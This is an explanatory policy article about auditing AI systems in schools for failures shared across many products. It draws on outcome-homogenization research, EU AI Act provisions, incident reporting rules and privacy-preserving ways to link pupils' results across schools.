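The best way to find shared failures is to give the same cases to many schools' AI systems and record which systems fail on each case. Even a careful audit of one school can't show which failures are shared. Nobody seems to run a multi-school audit of this kind in education yet. EU law gives authorities some of the powers they would need to run one, but its main duties for AI in education don't start until December 2027.

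### What an audit of one school misses

Suppose ten well-qualified pupils apply to three schools, each with room for all ten. Each school uses an AI model that wrongly rejects two of them.

| | Same pupils rejected | Different pupils rejected |
|---|---|---|
| School 1 rejects | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| School 2 rejects | Ana, Ben | Cara, Dev |
| School 3 rejects | Ana, Ben | Eli, Fay |
| Each school's error rate | 20% | 20% |
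| Pupils with no offer | 2 | 0 |

An auditor at any one school would report the same 20% error rate in both cases and would not learn that every school had rejected Ana and Ben.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example about employers. Its method starts with a failure matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. A cell contains 1 if the system fails that person and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a column is that system's error rate, and a row with only 1s is a systemic failure.

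The researchers then compare the share of such rows with the rate expected if failures were independent, as in the measure of outcome homogenization. For the three schools, the expected rate is 0.8%, while the share is 20% when all three reject Ana and Ben.

### What the method found

Toups and colleagues applied the method to commercial systems made by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon from 2020 to 2022. They compared three competing systems on each of eleven text, image and speech datasets. On all eleven, the three failed together more often than independent systems would have. The table shows one dataset of each kind.

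| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB (emotions in faces) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| WAIMAI (sentiment of text) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

When the most accurate speech system failed, both of its competitors also failed 59% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 12%.

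Some of the cases were simply hard, which is why there are disputes over null models. To explain the results by difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues would have had to assume that about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. All three systems also failed on some pictures of faces that human labellers found easy.

The method can also reveal unequal treatment. On 656 images of skin lesions, two AI models failed together on the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than their error rates predicted. On the lightest skin, they failed together slightly less often than predicted. Two dermatologists shared even more failures than the models did, but the excess over the predicted rate didn't vary significantly with skin tone.

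Better models didn't necessarily help the people whom every system failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system got a net 303 more WAIMAI texts right. It fixed its errors on 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that both competitors already got wrong, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same.

Those systems are much older than today's chatbots, but newer tests show a similar pattern. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests each. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 44 chains, compared with the 0.2 expected if they had failed independently. When each model had eight attempts, 25 of those 44 chains were completed by at least one model. An audit that tests each system only once will therefore overstate how many cases every system fails.

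In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems all failed on the same 11 of 32 real patient cases, and they all missed the second fracture on one hip X-ray. The cases were deliberately unusual, so all seven would probably fail on a smaller share of ordinary patients. The hiring field study applied the same method to the records of real applicants.

### A register of the models in use

An auditor needs to know which products share a model, because those products are the most likely to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. When both agents ran on the same model, one failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. The correlation was weaker, but still present, when the agents used models from different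 vendors.

The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems will provide only part of this information. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, companies must register their high-risk systems, and public authorities must register which ones they use. *Annex VIII* lists what they must enter.

| What an auditor needs to know | Is it in the EU database? |
|---|---|
| The product's name and purpose | Yes |
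| Which public authorities use it | Yes |
| Which private schools use it | Only if they choose to register |
| The underlying model and its version | No specific field |
| When the model last changed | No specific field |

A ministry could add the missing fields to its own register and require vendors to update them whenever the model changes. *IBIB* (2026) proposes testing AI systems by serving route, the path a request takes to reach the model, not just by the model's name. Some of the failures it recorded came from the software connecting a product to its model. The register should therefore also record who hosts the model and which version of the vendor's instructions is in use.

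### The same questions at every school

Once the register exists, the auditor can submit the same test items to each school's product, using the school's normal settings. Testing only the underlying model would miss faults in the vendor's filters and instructions. To test AI markers, the auditor might use 500 old exam answers that several teachers have marked separately, including some by second-language writers and some that use unusual but correct methods.

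An auditor can also use the register to compare pairs of products that share a model with pairs that don't. Suppose all the products have about the same error rate, but two products that share a model both fail on 8% of items, while two with different models both fail on 5%. Hard items affect both kinds of pair, so the extra 3 percentage points probably come from sharing a model or something that usually goes with it, such as the same host. This comparison avoids some of the argument over null models, but the auditor should still report the 5%, because those errors harm pupils too.

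The auditor should check explanations as well as answers. On one multiple-choice case in *ClinEdge*, all seven systems chose the right option, but three had misread the image. Similarly, an AI tutor can give the right answer with an explanation that misleads the pupil on the next question.

Researchers need to record every attempt, including those that fail for technical reasons. In one of *IBIB*'s tests, the software recorded how many requests it had successfully retried but not which tasks they belonged to, so the researchers couldn't trace the original failures.

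The auditor should repeat the test after each major update and list which items improved and which got worse. If an update fixes 40 items and breaks 40 others, the overall error rate stays the same, but different pupils get wrong marks.

### Following a learner without knowing her name

To find out whether the same real pupil is turned away repeatedly, the auditor has to link that pupil's results from several schools, because test items can't show this. The schools could use a shared secret key to turn each pupil's national student number into a code, so that a pupil has the same code at every school. The auditor would receive the codes and results but not the key.

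Codes don't fully protect her, because an unusual combination of courses could still identify her. The Federation of American Scientists suggests two more protections. One is a secure enclave, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse records but not take them away. The other is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Noise that typically changes a count by 3 hardly matters for a group of 300 pupils, but it could hide a serious problem in a group of 5.

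Failures that affect small groups are hard to detect even without added noise. In the hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and their results for Black applicants covered only 772 of the 1,746 positions. They expect this led them to underestimate the harm. A school with four deaf pupils can't learn much from its own results, but an auditor could combine results from 100 such schools using the same version of a model. Combining them might hide one school with bad settings, so the auditor should also check for schools that stand out.

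### Who could hold the data?

A vendor already holds results from all its customers, so pymetrics could give Bommasani and colleagues data on 156 employers. But a vendor can't see whether a competitor's product also rejected the same pupil. An exam board or a national admissions service can more easily see results across vendors. A ministry could also collect them, but it may not want to publicise faults in a tutor it chose, so independent researchers should do the analysis.

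Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and its agreement with the researchers didn't let it veto their findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that those findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

Existing American rules do little to reveal failures that span many employers. Large employers report on their staff to the federal government, but only in totals, so nobody can use the reports to follow an applicant from one employer to another. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but its guidance appears to let auditors merge data from many employers, which can hide discrimination at one of them. Employers also have some discretion over whether the city's law applies to them.

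US school districts can ask for audit rights in their contracts. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a standard clause that would give the district, the state or an independent evaluator access to a vendor's performance records. Districts that bought the same product could use such clauses to commission a joint audit.

### What EU authorities can demand

Market surveillance authorities in EU countries enforce the rules for products, including AI systems. They can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. They can also propose a joint investigation with the Commission if a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in two or more countries, according to the legal text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

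The EU's AI Office generally supervises an AI product when the same company makes both the product and its underlying model, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. If a university marked essays with an OpenAI product, the AI Office would probably supervise it. If the university used a local vendor's marking tool built on the same OpenAI model, a national authority normally would. The two regulators would have to share their findings to discover a fault common to both products.

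A national authority may also need information that only the model's developer has. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as worded before the 2026 amendments, the authority could ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the Office had to pass on the relevant information within 30 days. Article 77 lets national bodies that protect rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documents held by the authorities and request tests.

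These powers mainly concern whether a particular system follows the rules. They don't clearly give anyone a right to link a pupil's results across schools.

Many existing products may also be exempt from the rules for years. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply to a system on the market before 2 December 2027 only if it changes substantially after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they don't change. A private university could therefore keep using an old AI marker that the rules don't cover, even after its underlying model is replaced, unless the replacement counts as a substantial change.

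### Reporting errors and warning other schools

When the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. They will normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only two for a "widespread infringement", according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. If a school can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it must report the incident itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

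National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident. The Commission could therefore notice that incidents in several countries involve the same model, if the reports include its name.

Many marking errors may not count as serious incidents. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) lists the outcomes that make an incident serious, such as death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against disabled pupils by an AI marker could qualify, but a technical fault that gave 1,400 essays the wrong marks might not.

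The reporting rules also affect how quickly a provider can fix a fault, because the provider must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find. A provider that wants to restore an earlier version immediately should therefore notify them at once and keep a copy of the faulty version.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would cover more ordinary errors. Districts would have perhaps 48 to 72 hours to notify families and the state education department of significant harms, including widespread errors that affect several students. But a district in another state that uses the same product might never hear about the problem.

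Complaints usually reveal errors only where someone thinks to complain. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that requests to rescore written answers on Texas's reading tests rose more than twentyfold between spring 2024 and spring 2026. An official at a school accountability centre attributed the increase to growing awareness as superintendents talked to each other and the media covered the issue. To estimate how many errors remain in districts that made no requests, the state could rescore a random sample of their answers.

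Once an auditor has confirmed an error, the register shows which other schools to warn. The warning should name the affected versions and dates and include an example of the error, so that each school can find the pupils concerned. In 1999, an error by the testing company CTB/McGraw-Hill wrongly sent more than 8,000 New York City students to summer school. *Error Affects Test Results In Six States* (Viadero, 1999) reports that it also affected results in at least five other states, four of which the company notified that September. Late corrections can still matter. After another company's scoring error in Mississippi, rescoring made 12 students in seven districts eligible to graduate, according to *Vendor scored thousands of state tests incorrectly, MDE finds*.

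### Secrets, privacy and missing answers

An auditor can submit test items without seeing a product's code, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle than they might seem. When the details matter, schools can follow the Federation of American Scientists' suggestion to publish a plain summary and give regulators a confidential technical appendix.

Privacy law is a harder problem, because auditors need sensitive information, such as pupils' ethnicity or disabilities, to check whether a model treats groups differently. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act expanded the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, but they don't require anyone to carry out these checks. The law firm Orrick notes that the use must be strictly necessary, with safeguards that include considering less sensitive or artificial data first, limiting access and deleting the data promptly.

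An auditor may also not know the right decision. Several teachers can mark an exam answer without seeing the AI's mark, and the auditor can report the teachers' disagreements separately. Admissions and hiring decisions are harder to check. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people rejected from every position they applied to would have been good at those jobs. If a student rejected by one college does well at another, that is evidence of a mistake, but a student rejected by every college has no college results to examine. Colleges that fill a few places by lottery would gain some evidence about such students.

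Finally, test items can leak. When an auditor submits a question to an AI tutor, the provider receives a copy, and a later model may learn the answer in training. The auditor can forbid training on the items by contract, but should also reserve some unused items for each new round. If a model gets 95% of the old items right and 85% of new ones of similar difficulty, some of the old items have probably leaked. A leak could also hide a shared fault, because several companies' models might learn the leaked answers without getting better at helping pupils.
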